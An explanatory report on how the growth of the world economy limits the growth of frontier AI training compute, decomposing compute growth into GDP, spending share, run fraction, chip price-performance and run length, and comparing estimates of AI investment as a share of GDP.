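# How the growth of the economy limits the growth of AI training compute

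## Why spending on compute cannot outgrow the economy for ever

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the leading models, it has grown by a factor of four to five each year for more than a decade. Better chips account for part of this growth, but most of it comes from developers spending more money. The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year, so spending on training can keep multiplying only until it makes up a large share of the economy. After that, spending can grow no faster than the economy, and any faster growth in training compute has to come from chips getting cheaper.

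The slowdown would matter because compute has been one of the main drivers of better AI. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list it with algorithms and data as an input to progress at the frontier. They warn that if AI investments fail to generate revenue and companies cut back, the yearly fivefold rise in training compute would slow substantially, and progress would depend more on better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the link formally, and finds that slower growth in compute proportionally slows growth in the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

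### The basic quantities

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Older work often uses petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that a standard laptop would need about a year to do that much. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days to train, or roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

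The compute stock is the processing capacity of all AI chips installed at a given time, in operations per second. A training run uses part of that capacity for weeks or months. Developers and cloud companies add to the stock by buying chips, and it shrinks as old chips fail or fall out of use. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats the compute stock this way and assumes that costs rise more than quadratically with the speed of investment, because suppliers need time to expand.

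The money for new chips is mostly capital expenditure (capex), which is what a company spends in a year on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power plants. A handful of hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, do much of this buying. According to Epoch AI, five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

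Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Nominal GDP uses current prices, while real GDP removes the effect of inflation. Their growth rates can differ enough to distort a projection. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s April tables, *Statistical Appendix* (2026), show world output rising from $118.2 trillion in 2025 to $126.3 trillion in 2026. That is an increase of almost 7 percent, but real growth is 3.1 percent, and the rest reflects inflation and movements in exchange rates. The IMF lowered its real growth forecast for 2026 to 3.0 percent in July and raised it back to 3.1 percent in October, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

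The spending share, meaning AI investment in a year divided by GDP, also depends on which economy's GDP it uses. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market prices, so the same AI investment is about four times as large a share of American GDP as of world GDP. Growth rates differ too; the October forecast for the United States is 2.3 percent.

Compute grows so fast that percentages become awkward, so researchers in this field usually quote growth factors. A growth factor is the number that multiplies a quantity each year. An economy growing 3 percent a year has a growth factor of 1.03x, and a quantity that quadruples every year has one of 4x.

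### An identity for training compute

Training compute is the product of five terms:

training compute = GDP × spending share × fraction of that spending used for one training run × price-performance × a factor for run length and chip use

or, in symbols,

C = Y × s × f × p × u.

GDP times the spending share gives the dollars spent on AI in a year. Multiplying by the fraction f gives the dollars' worth of chips that work on one model. Multiplying that by price-performance, the computing capacity that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, gives operations per second. Multiplying by the length of the run in seconds, and by the proportion of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, gives the number of operations in the run.

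| Symbol | Term | Unit | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | Real GDP | Constant dollars per year | Ordinary economic growth |
| s | Spending share | Fraction of GDP | Cannot pass 1 for the world |
| f | Fraction used for one run | Ratio | Cannot take more than the whole compute stock |
| p | Price-performance | Operations per second per constant dollar | Chip technology and, eventually, physics |
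| u | Run length × chip use | Seconds | Developers' patience; chips cannot be more than fully busy |

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* illustrates the last term with an example. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second. A thousand of them running for two months at 30 percent of peak speed perform more than 10^24 FLOP. Running the same chips for twice as long doubles the total.

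The identity holds by definition, but two details can lead to errors in using it. First, Y and p must both be in nominal dollars or both in constant dollars. A forecaster who multiplies nominal GDP growth by a price-performance trend in constant dollars counts inflation as computing power. Second, f measures a run's chips against one year's spending, but chips last several years, so a run can also use chips bought in earlier years. If purchases of capacity grow by a factor g each year and no chips are retired, the stock is g/(g − 1) times the latest year's purchases, which is 1.7 times at g = 2.5 and 3.3 times at g = 1.44. When purchases grow more slowly, the stock therefore becomes larger relative to each year's purchases. This softens the effect on training runs for a few years but does not change the growth rate that compute settles into.

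Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln C = ln Y + ln s + ln f + ln p + ln u.

The yearly change in each logarithm is that term's growth rate, so the growth rates add:

growth of C = growth of Y + growth of s + growth of f + growth of p + growth of u.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) calculates in a footnote how fast spending must grow, by counting doublings (logarithms to base 2). Training compute that doubles every six months doubles four times in two years, a 16-fold rise. Chip efficiency doubles once in that time at the traditional pace of Moore's law. Spending has to supply the other three doublings, an eightfold rise in two years, or slightly less than a tripling every year. Attributing all growth not due to better chips to spending somewhat overstates its part, since some of the growth came from longer training runs.

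### Why the share must stop growing

AI investment is part of world output, so its share of that output cannot exceed 1. A country can temporarily invest more than it produces by borrowing and importing from others, but the world as a whole cannot. If the share starts at s₀, its average continuously compounded growth rate over T years can therefore be at most ln(1/s₀)/T. Suppose AI investment is 1 percent of world GDP. The share could then grow by at most about 58 percent a year on average over ten years, and by less than 10 percent a year over fifty. The bound shrinks to zero as T grows, so the share may rise indefinitely but cannot keep growing at a fixed percentage rate.

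The same reasoning applies to f and u. A developer that gives a rising fraction of its chips to one training run has fewer left for experiments and for serving customers, and the fraction cannot exceed 100 percent. Epoch AI estimates that such reallocation could keep training compute growing fivefold for only one or two years after growth in a developer's stock slows. There may be more room worldwide than within any one company, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Acquiring all the rest would still give a single developer only a one-time gain.

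The length of training runs has a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, found that runs had been getting 20 percent longer each year. It judged that they were unlikely to exceed a year, because a developer halfway through a very long run would be stuck with outdated methods. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained for 72 days. Extending such a run to a full year would multiply its compute by five, which is about how much training compute has recently grown each year.

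With s, f and u level, their growth rates drop out of the sum:

long-run growth of C = growth of Y + growth of p.

If training compute grows 4.5x a year, the economy 3 percent and chip price-performance 1.4x, then economic growth and better chips together increase compute by 1.03 × 1.4, or about 1.44x a year. The rest has to come from the spending share, the fraction and the run factor, so their product must rise about 3.1x every year. When these three stop rising, training compute grows only about 1.44x a year, and a tenfold increase takes more than six years instead of eighteen months.

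These round numbers are illustrative but close to the measured ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 5x a year for training compute since 2020 and 1.49x for chip performance per dollar since 2023, while *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses 1.37x for hardware efficiency. Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, compute grows about 1.41x a year with the lower chip figure and 1.53x with the higher. Economic growth matters even less at ordinary rates, because the difference between 2 and 4 percent growth in the world economy is small compared with the yearly gain from chips.

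### An early version of the argument

Lohn and Musser made a calculation of this kind in January 2022, when the accepted trend was far steeper. Researchers at OpenAI had found that the compute used to train record-setting models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew more than 11x a year. Lohn and Musser priced that trend at Google's cloud rates and extended it. They projected that the cost of the largest training run would pass the yearly budget of the Apollo programme in October 2024 and the entire GDP of the United States in June 2026. Falling compute prices would delay the GDP crossing only slightly, to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two.

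They concluded that the trend would break well before 2026, and it did. On Epoch AI's measure, frontier training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020, and Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a current frontier run at around $500 million. The earlier trend and Epoch AI's are based on different selections of models, so the slowdown may be less sharp than the figures suggest. Growth of 5x a year is still very fast. The calculation gave a date by which the earlier rate had to end, but no argument based only on the size of the economy can predict what rate will replace it.

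Cheaper chips have only a small effect because fast exponential growth quickly makes up for a large difference in the starting point. In the illustration, the bounded terms rise 3.1x a year. If the share of the economy spent on compute accounted for all of that rise, it would grow from 1 percent to 100 percent in about four years. Starting from 0.1 percent, it would take about six years, so a tenfold error in the starting share changes the date by only two years.

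### What the argument leaves open

It is uncertain how soon growth in training compute will have to slow. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that power, chip production and data would probably allow growth of about 4x a year through 2030 if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, and its *AI in 2030* argues that investment can also stay on trend until then. Other constraints may slow growth before the size of the economy does. Construction takes time, and Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. Growth may also slow to protect profits. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* finds that training compute is growing faster than would maximise a developer's profit under most assumptions about how demand responds to better models, though some assumptions do fit the present pace. Companies may also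 run short of their own cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the combined capital expenditure of five hyperscalers on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months.

The ceiling used in a projection is the highest share of the economy that could sustainably be spent on compute. That share certainly cannot exceed 100 percent, but this limit is too high to be useful, because people also need food, housing and everything else. A realistic ceiling is much lower, and it must be estimated from evidence about what economies have sustained before and what returns AI can earn, since logic alone does not determine it.

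The largest disagreement is over how fast the economy will grow. The 3 percent in the illustration assumes that AI has not yet changed the economy much. If AI raises output substantially, Y grows faster and the permitted growth of compute rises with it, one for one in logarithms. AI that designs better chips would also raise the permitted growth, through p. People who expect a sharp slowdown around 2030 and people who expect AI to lift the limit can both accept the identity while disagreeing about the values of its terms. Price-performance could also improve more slowly than expected. Lohn and Musser found that the price of computation had hardly fallen between 2017 and 2021, and Epoch AI found it nearly flat until mid-2024, before a new generation of chips roughly doubled the computation a dollar bought.

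A projection built on the identity goes through these steps:

1. Split the past growth of training compute into the five terms, to see how much came from spending.
2. Measure the present spending share, for a named country or for the world.
3. Choose a ceiling for that share, and check whether AI revenue and outside finance could carry spending up to it.
4. Work out when spending reaches the ceiling and how fast compute grows afterwards.
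5. Drop the assumption of ordinary economic growth: calculate how fast the economy would have to grow to keep compute on its old path, and whether AI could bring that about.
6. Translate slower growth in compute into slower growth in what AI systems can do.

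## Splitting compute growth into its sources

Nearly all the measurements used in the identity come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from technical papers, financial filings and company disclosures. The estimates cover different periods, and some are very uncertain. The ranges in the table are 90 percent confidence intervals.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Range | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | 4x to 6x | since 2020 |
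| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4x | 1.3x to 1.5x | since 2020 |
| Chip price-performance | 1.49x | 1.36x to 1.66x | 2023 to 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 3.3x | 2.7x to 4.1x | 2022 to 2025 |
| The same, without the surge of 2023 | 2.5x | none published | since 2024 |

### Training compute and the cost of a run

The usual estimate that training compute grows four to five times a year comes from a review by Epoch AI with data up to May 2024. The training compute of notable models had grown 4.1x a year since 2010. Among models that ranked in the top ten at release, growth averaged 5.3x a year but slowed to 4.2x after about 2018. This later rate depends heavily on the choice of models, because including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time, cuts it to 3.3x.

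Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes in a footnote that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025, so the most recent part of this trend is based on little data. The largest training run on record is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. It used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 had 28 months earlier, which is growth of 4x a year. At that pace, some developer should by now have trained a model with more than 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but no public estimate confirms this.

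Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 246 million H100 chip-hours and cost $490 million, or roughly $2 per chip-hour. When a developer publishes less, outsiders have to estimate the cost from the number of operations. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) divide a run's operations by the number one chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. For two Chinese developers, they assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of peak speed in the main phase of training and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The lowest and highest cost estimates these ranges allow differ almost fivefold, so any single estimate made this way is rough.

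Growth rates are less sensitive to such assumptions, because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year, which is consistent with compute growing 5x a year and each dollar buying about 1.4x more compute each year. But Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. Growth of 3.5x a year would have made it more than sixty times as much. Either growth in the cost of the most expensive runs has slowed, or Epoch AI's data is missing those runs. The lack of data since early 2025 makes it hard to tell which.

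### Faster chips and cheaper computing

A training run's compute can also be split into physical factors, namely the number of chips, how long they run and how fast they are. For models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips grew 1.69x a year, training time 1.53x and chip speed 1.41x. Measured in logarithms, these account for about 40, 33 and 27 percent of the growth. Better use of each chip may have added another 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had the data needed to estimate this.

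These figures cannot be used directly in the identity, which is expressed in dollars. New chips are faster partly because they cost more. Nvidia's GB300 performs about 200 times as much computation as its P100 of 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so according to Epoch AI it is about 37 times as cost-effective. A forecaster who used chip speed instead of price-performance would attribute to better technology some growth that came from higher spending.

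The 1.49x figure for price-performance is a spending-weighted average over all chips sold in twelve quarters. Price-performance was 23 percent better for chips bought in 2024 than for those bought in 2023, and 91 percent better for chips bought in 2025 than for those bought in 2024. The data include only one big change of chip generation, so the average could easily shift once the next is included. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was 1.35x, with a range of 1.25x to 1.47x, and a projection should probably try both 1.35x and 1.49x.

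Servers make up only 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If performance per server dollar rises 1.49x while the other costs per unit of computing stay the same, total computing per dollar rises only about 1.25x. This case is pessimistic, because newer chips also do more per watt and so need less building and power for the same work. Scarcity can also raise prices temporarily. Epoch AI reports that the hourly rent of AI chips rose by around 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May.

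### Why training runs stop getting longer

Run length has supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. Since a long run gets stuck with outdated methods and hardware, there is a best length for a developer with a fixed set of chips and a fixed finishing date. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L is worth

L × e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, improves 3x a year and price-performance 1.35x. Then g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, about 8.6 months.

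The best length for a training run depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve, which Epoch AI can only place between 2x and 6x a year. At 2x the best run lasts a year, and at 6x it lasts less than six months. Combining all the uncertainties, Epoch AI puts the limit at 6.1 to 14.2 months and expects runs to reach it around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, compute growth falls from 5x a year to about 3.6x unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

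### The world's supply of chips

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Epoch fitted this trend to quarterly chip sales, so strictly it describes growth in additions to the compute stock. The sales figures are also estimates, because companies do not disclose exact numbers for most types of chip (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*).

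The 3.3x figure combines a boom with the slower growth that followed. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that sales of computing power grew roughly 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5x a year from 2024 on, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. The 2.5x figure is better for a projection that starts today, and it also fits the other measurements. Hyperscalers have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70 percent a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5.

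Training compute has therefore grown about twice as fast each year as the supply of new computing power. Longer runs explain a factor of 1.4. The remaining 1.4 must come from leading labs taking a larger fraction of the world's chips, putting a larger fraction of their own chips into one run, or using them better. Growth of 5x then splits into

5 ≈ 1.7 (world spending) × 1.49 (price-performance) × 1.4 (run length) × 1.4 (larger fractions and better use).

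Measured in logarithms, world spending supplies about a third of the growth and cheaper computing a quarter. The last factor supplies the other two fifths, and its terms are bounded even if spending keeps growing. A lab has to pay for a larger fraction of the world's chips, so part of the last factor also appears as spending in the lab's own accounts. The split is approximate because the 5x covers the years since 2020 and the 2.5x only those since 2024. If frontier runs have slowed unnoticed since early 2025, the last factor is smaller.

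The hardware for another large increase in training compute exists. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the computing power of that many H100 chips. If the whole site trained one model for 8.6 months at 30 percent of peak speed, it would perform about 10^28 FLOP, some twenty times the compute used for Grok 4. Training compute growing 5x a year from Grok 4 would reach that level around the middle of 2027. After that, single sites may grow too slowly to sustain the trend. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3x a year. If single sites fell behind, developers would have to spread training runs over several sites.

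### From one training run to world GDP

A training run is a small part of what the AI industry buys. OpenAI is the best documented case among the leading labs.

| Level | Dollars | Fraction of the next level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | $0.5 billion | about 10% |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | $5 billion | about three quarters (about half in 2025) |
| OpenAI's total compute | $7 billion in 2024, $16 billion in 2025, about $50 billion planned for 2026 | 10 to 15% of world AI compute at the end of 2025 |
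| World AI investment, 2026 | about $1 trillion | 0.8% |
| World GDP, 2026 | $126 trillion | |

Before the final training run, which produces the released model, a lab spends heavily on running smaller experiments, generating synthetic data and training models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the two kinds of spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research costs when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others, so the low share does not seem to depend on a company's size.

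The data still cover only three companies, and MiniMax's figure depends on an uncertain estimate for one family of video models. The percentages also measure spending, and because chips sit idle more often during experiments, final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations than of spending. Labs could resolve these uncertainties by publishing more data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) counts how labs divide their research spending among staff, data and computing as one of the biggest unknowns in modelling AI progress.

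Labs also need compute for inference, or running finished models for users. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that inference took roughly half of the company's compute by 2025. The fraction left for research had fallen, so this part of the identity can slow the growth of training compute as well as speed it up.

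At the end of 2025, the five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. If the delay is one quarter, 16 million were in operation and the five labs used 38 percent of them. If it is two quarters, only 12 million were in operation and the labs used 51 percent. Epoch AI concludes that the five labs probably had less than half of the total. The rest went to smaller developers, to models for images, biology or robotics, and to the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

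If final runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, as in the year before, then multiplying these fractions implies that final runs used about 5 percent of all its compute and around 0.6 percent of the world's. Dollar figures are harder to combine this way, because a lab that rents its chips pays for them over several years, whereas investment figures record the whole price at the start. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt in up-front costs, building them would cost about $72 billion, more than four times OpenAI's compute bill for the year.

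The usual mistake is to skip the middle of the table and compare the cost of one run directly with GDP, which overstates the room left for growth. Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, about 0.0004 percent of world output, and at 3.5x a year the cost of the largest run would take more than six years to reach 1 percent. But world AI investment is already close to 1 percent of output, some 2,000 times the cost of that run. If the ratio stayed the same, AI investment would be twenty times GDP by the time a single run cost 1 percent of GDP. Lohn and Musser's projection, in which a single run overtakes the American economy, also leaves out the rest of the industry's spending. The omission doesn't undermine their argument, because they only wanted a date by which the trend had to break, and including that spending would have made the date earlier.

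Labs have been raising the fraction of the world's AI investment used for a single training run, so it would also be wrong to treat the ratio as fixed.

### Gains that come only once

Economic growth and better chip technology can continue for decades. Other sources raise the level of training compute and then stop, so how long they could replace growing budgets depends on how much of each is left.

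**Longer runs.** If run length has followed its trend, frontier training runs in December 2026 last about seven and a half months. Extending them to the limit of 8.6 months would multiply training compute by only 1.15. If the limit is 14.2 months, the top of its range, the multiplier is 1.9, and at the bottom of the range runs can't get any longer. A lab whose runs are still as short as Llama 3.1 405B's, which took 72 days, has more room to extend them.

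**A larger fraction for the final run.** OpenAI could make its final training run 2.4x larger by matching the 22.6 percent that MiniMax devotes to its own, but it would have to run fewer experiments. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from others what works and should need less experimentation, so a leader may find it hard to match MiniMax's figure.

**A larger share of the world's chips.** Anthropic and OpenAI are already growing faster than the industry. Anthropic's compute spending is rising 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two labs start with 20 percent of world compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. A lab that starts with one eighth of the world's chips gains 2x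 if its share rises to a quarter and 4x if it rises to half.

**Lower chip margins.** Nvidia sells its chips well above cost. Google and Amazon design their own and pay manufacturers a smaller margin. On Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 gave 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Google's TPU v6e gave 2.5 times as much. These figures overstate both companies' advantage, because they compare the companies' procurement costs with Nvidia's market prices. Since servers are 60 percent of the cost of a data centre, performance per dollar for the whole data centre rises by a factor of at most about 1.4 to 1.6. This gain also can't be repeated, because margins can't be cut below zero.

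**Chips from earlier years.** If growth in chip purchases drops from 2.5x to 1.44x a year and no chips retire, the total stock of chips still grows faster than annual purchases, by a cumulative factor of 1.3x after one year, 1.5x after two and 1.7x after four.

If AI spending stops outgrowing the economy, the lasting sources supply 1.44x a year, as in the earlier illustration, so growth of 4.5x a year needs another 3.1x every year from one-time gains. If the one-time gains multiply to a total factor of G, they can sustain that growth for ln G / ln 3.1 years. The cautious and generous columns below show how much this number of years can vary, but they are not forecasts.

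| One-time gain | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | 1.0x | 1.15x | 1.9x |
| Larger fraction for the final run | 1.3x | 2.4x | 5x |
| Larger fraction of the world's chips | 1.5x | 2x | 4x |
| Lower chip margins | 1.0x | 1.4x | 1.6x |
| Chips from earlier years | 1.3x | 1.5x | 1.7x |
| All together (G) | 2.5x | 12x | 103x |
| Years of 4.5x growth | 0.8 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

A fortyfold difference in G changes the answer by little more than three years. The generous case is also hard to believe, because it puts 48 percent of research compute into the final run and then makes the run 1.9 times as long, which would leave less than a tenth of research compute for experiments. About two years seems a fair guess.

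That guess assumes the gains will still be available when spending stalls, but labs are already using them up. The first three gains in the middle column combine to 5.5x. If training compute keeps growing twice as fast as the supply of chips, they will be gone in about two and a half years. Training compute will then grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips, even with AI investment still rising 70 percent a year. Epoch AI calculates that for the leading labs to keep increasing training compute 4x a year after that, world AI investment would have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

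## Measuring how much of the economy AI investment takes

Published estimates of AI's share of the economy in 2026 range from 0.8 percent to about 3 percent, mostly because they use different definitions. The spending share depends on which companies are counted, how much of their spending is attributed to AI, whether the total includes buildings and power supply, and whether it is divided by US or world output.

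### Hyperscaler capex or AI investment

The easiest measure of AI investment to find is the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, because listed companies report it every quarter and analysts forecast it. In August 2026 the consensus forecast for the American hyperscalers was $794 billion for the year. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) points out several drawbacks of this measure. The figure leaves out private companies and companies outside the United States, and it includes some spending unrelated to AI. It also doesn't measure investment within the United States, since part of the money pays for data centres abroad.

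A hyperscaler can spend much of its capex outside its cloud business. Amazon's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was $78.7 billion, of which its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

To remove such spending, Goldman's economists subtract what the hyperscalers spent in 2022, because they think nearly all the increase since then has gone to AI. The investment company Vanguard puts hyperscaler capex in 2022 at $159 billion, which leaves about $635 billion. The economists then add all the capex of important private AI companies, and the increase since 2022 at other listed companies in the United States and abroad. Where they can, they leave out financial leases, to avoid counting equipment twice if one company reports it as a lease and another as a purchase. Their total is about $1 trillion worldwide, so companies other than the American hyperscalers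 must account for at least a third of it.

Goldman checked the total against the profits of companies that sell to the AI industry, and against government statistics and trade data. Both checks gave around $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the United States. But all three methods measure growth since about 2022, so they would share an error if much of that growth was unrelated to AI.

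Leases can also make capex understate AI investment. Meta has committed to pay 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent starting in 2028 and 2029. The other owners' 80 percent is AI investment too, but Meta's own spending during construction doesn't include it.

### Buildings and power

Goldman Sachs Global Institute's *Tracking Trillions* splits AI capex for 2026 into $494 billion for computing hardware, $232 billion for data centres and $39 billion for power. Counting only the hardware would make AI investment's share of the economy about 35 percent smaller. The $765 billion total is well below the $1 trillion that Goldman's economists published in August, partly because it uses projections of Nvidia's business from early March, before most of the year's upward revisions.

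The spending share should include buildings and power, since chips are useless without them and they draw on the same economy's resources. But the price-performance term must then include their cost too, and may rise more slowly than the price-performance of chips alone.

### Estimates from official statistics

Epoch AI measures AI investment in the United States from the national accounts instead of company reports. It adds up spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend, spending on data centre construction, and its own estimate of spending on networking equipment. By this measure, AI investment was about 0.8 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026 (Juniewicz, 2026, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*). Spending on all computing infrastructure was 1.5 percent, up from an average of 0.7 percent between 2015 and 2022.

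Goldman's estimate for the United States is 1.8 percent for the whole of 2026, more than twice Epoch AI's. Timing explains part of the difference, because spending rose steeply during the year. Fitzgerald's totals imply that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $133 billion in the first quarter, an annual rate 27 percent below their plans for the full year. Reducing Goldman's share by 27 percent gives 1.3 percent for the first quarter, still half a percentage point above Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI's three categories don't include separate power infrastructure, but that is only about 5 percent of the cost. Klein (2025) also argued in *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* that the official statistics probably don't fully capture investment by the five largest hyperscalers. Epoch AI's figure is therefore best read as a lower bound.

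### American or world GDP

Goldman's figures imply a US GDP of about $32 trillion in 2026, and the IMF puts world output at $126.3 trillion. Dividing the three investment totals by each of these figures gives six shares.

| Investment in 2026 | Amount | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment in the United States | $581 billion | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| All capex of American hyperscalers, worldwide | $794 billion | 2.5% | 0.6% |
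| AI investment worldwide | about $1 trillion | 3.1% | 0.8% |

Only the 1.8 percent and 0.8 percent figures measure an economy's investment as a share of its own output. Analysts often divide the hyperscalers' worldwide capex by American GDP, which overstates AI's share of the American economy.

A projection of training compute should use the world share, because AI companies buy chips and rent data centres in many countries. Goldman's published world share is 0.9 percent instead of 0.8. With the IMF's figure for world output, a 0.9 percent share would require at least $1.07 trillion of investment, so Goldman probably rounded its total down or used a lower figure for world GDP.

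### The main estimates compared

Three other estimates use different methods. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compares hyperscaler capex with American GDP. The market research firm TrendForce adds up the capex of nine cloud companies, five American (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and four Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecast of October 14. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution conference paper, starts from planned data centres and multiplies by their cost.

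| Source | What it counts | Divided by | 2026 | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz | AI hardware, data centre construction and networking in the US | US GDP | 0.8% (first quarter) | none |
| Goldman Sachs | AI investment in the US | US GDP | 1.8% | 2.5% in 2027, 2.8% in 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | AI investment worldwide | World GDP | 0.9% | 1.3% in 2027, 1.4% in 2028 |
| Slok | All hyperscaler capex | US GDP | none given | 1.4% in 2025, about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029 |
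| TrendForce, in EconoTimes | All capex of nine cloud companies | Dollars only | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion in 2027 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | Planned US data centres with their hardware and power supply | US GDP | none given | average of 3.63% over 2025 to 2032, about $10.3 trillion in all |

TrendForce's totals come to about 0.8 percent of world GDP in 2026 and 1.1 percent in 2027, if world output grows 5 or 6 percent in nominal dollars. These shares are close to Goldman's, but partly by coincidence. TrendForce overstates AI investment by including capex that isn't for AI, and understates it by leaving out every company beyond its nine.

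Goldman and Slok both expect the share to rise quickly until 2027 and then almost level off. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's series follows the same pattern, with hyperscaler capex staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion every year from 2027 to 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh's average is hard to reconcile with these forecasts. If the American share was 1.4 percent in 2025 and then followed Goldman's forecast to 2028, it would have to average about 5 percent from 2029 to 2032 for the eight-year average to reach 3.63 percent.

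### How the Brookings estimate works

Van Nieuwerburgh begins with a data centre campus that draws 200 megawatts, or a fifth of a gigawatt (GW). The building costs $2.2 billion, the additional power infrastructure $0.4 billion, and the computing equipment $5.6 billion. The total is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per GW.

He then estimates how much capacity the United States will build. In his September draft, developers complete 183 GW by 2032 and another 118 GW after that. The first part costs

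183 GW × $41 billion per GW = $7.5 trillion.

Developers will also spend money before the end of 2032 on sites that open later, and this spending must account for the remaining $2.8 trillion of the $10.3 trillion total. At the same cost per gigawatt, the 118 GW at those sites would cost $4.8 trillion, so the estimate implies that developers will spend almost three fifths of that by the end of 2032. Spread evenly over eight years, $10.3 trillion is about $1.29 trillion a year, or 3.63 percent of an average GDP of roughly $35.5 trillion.

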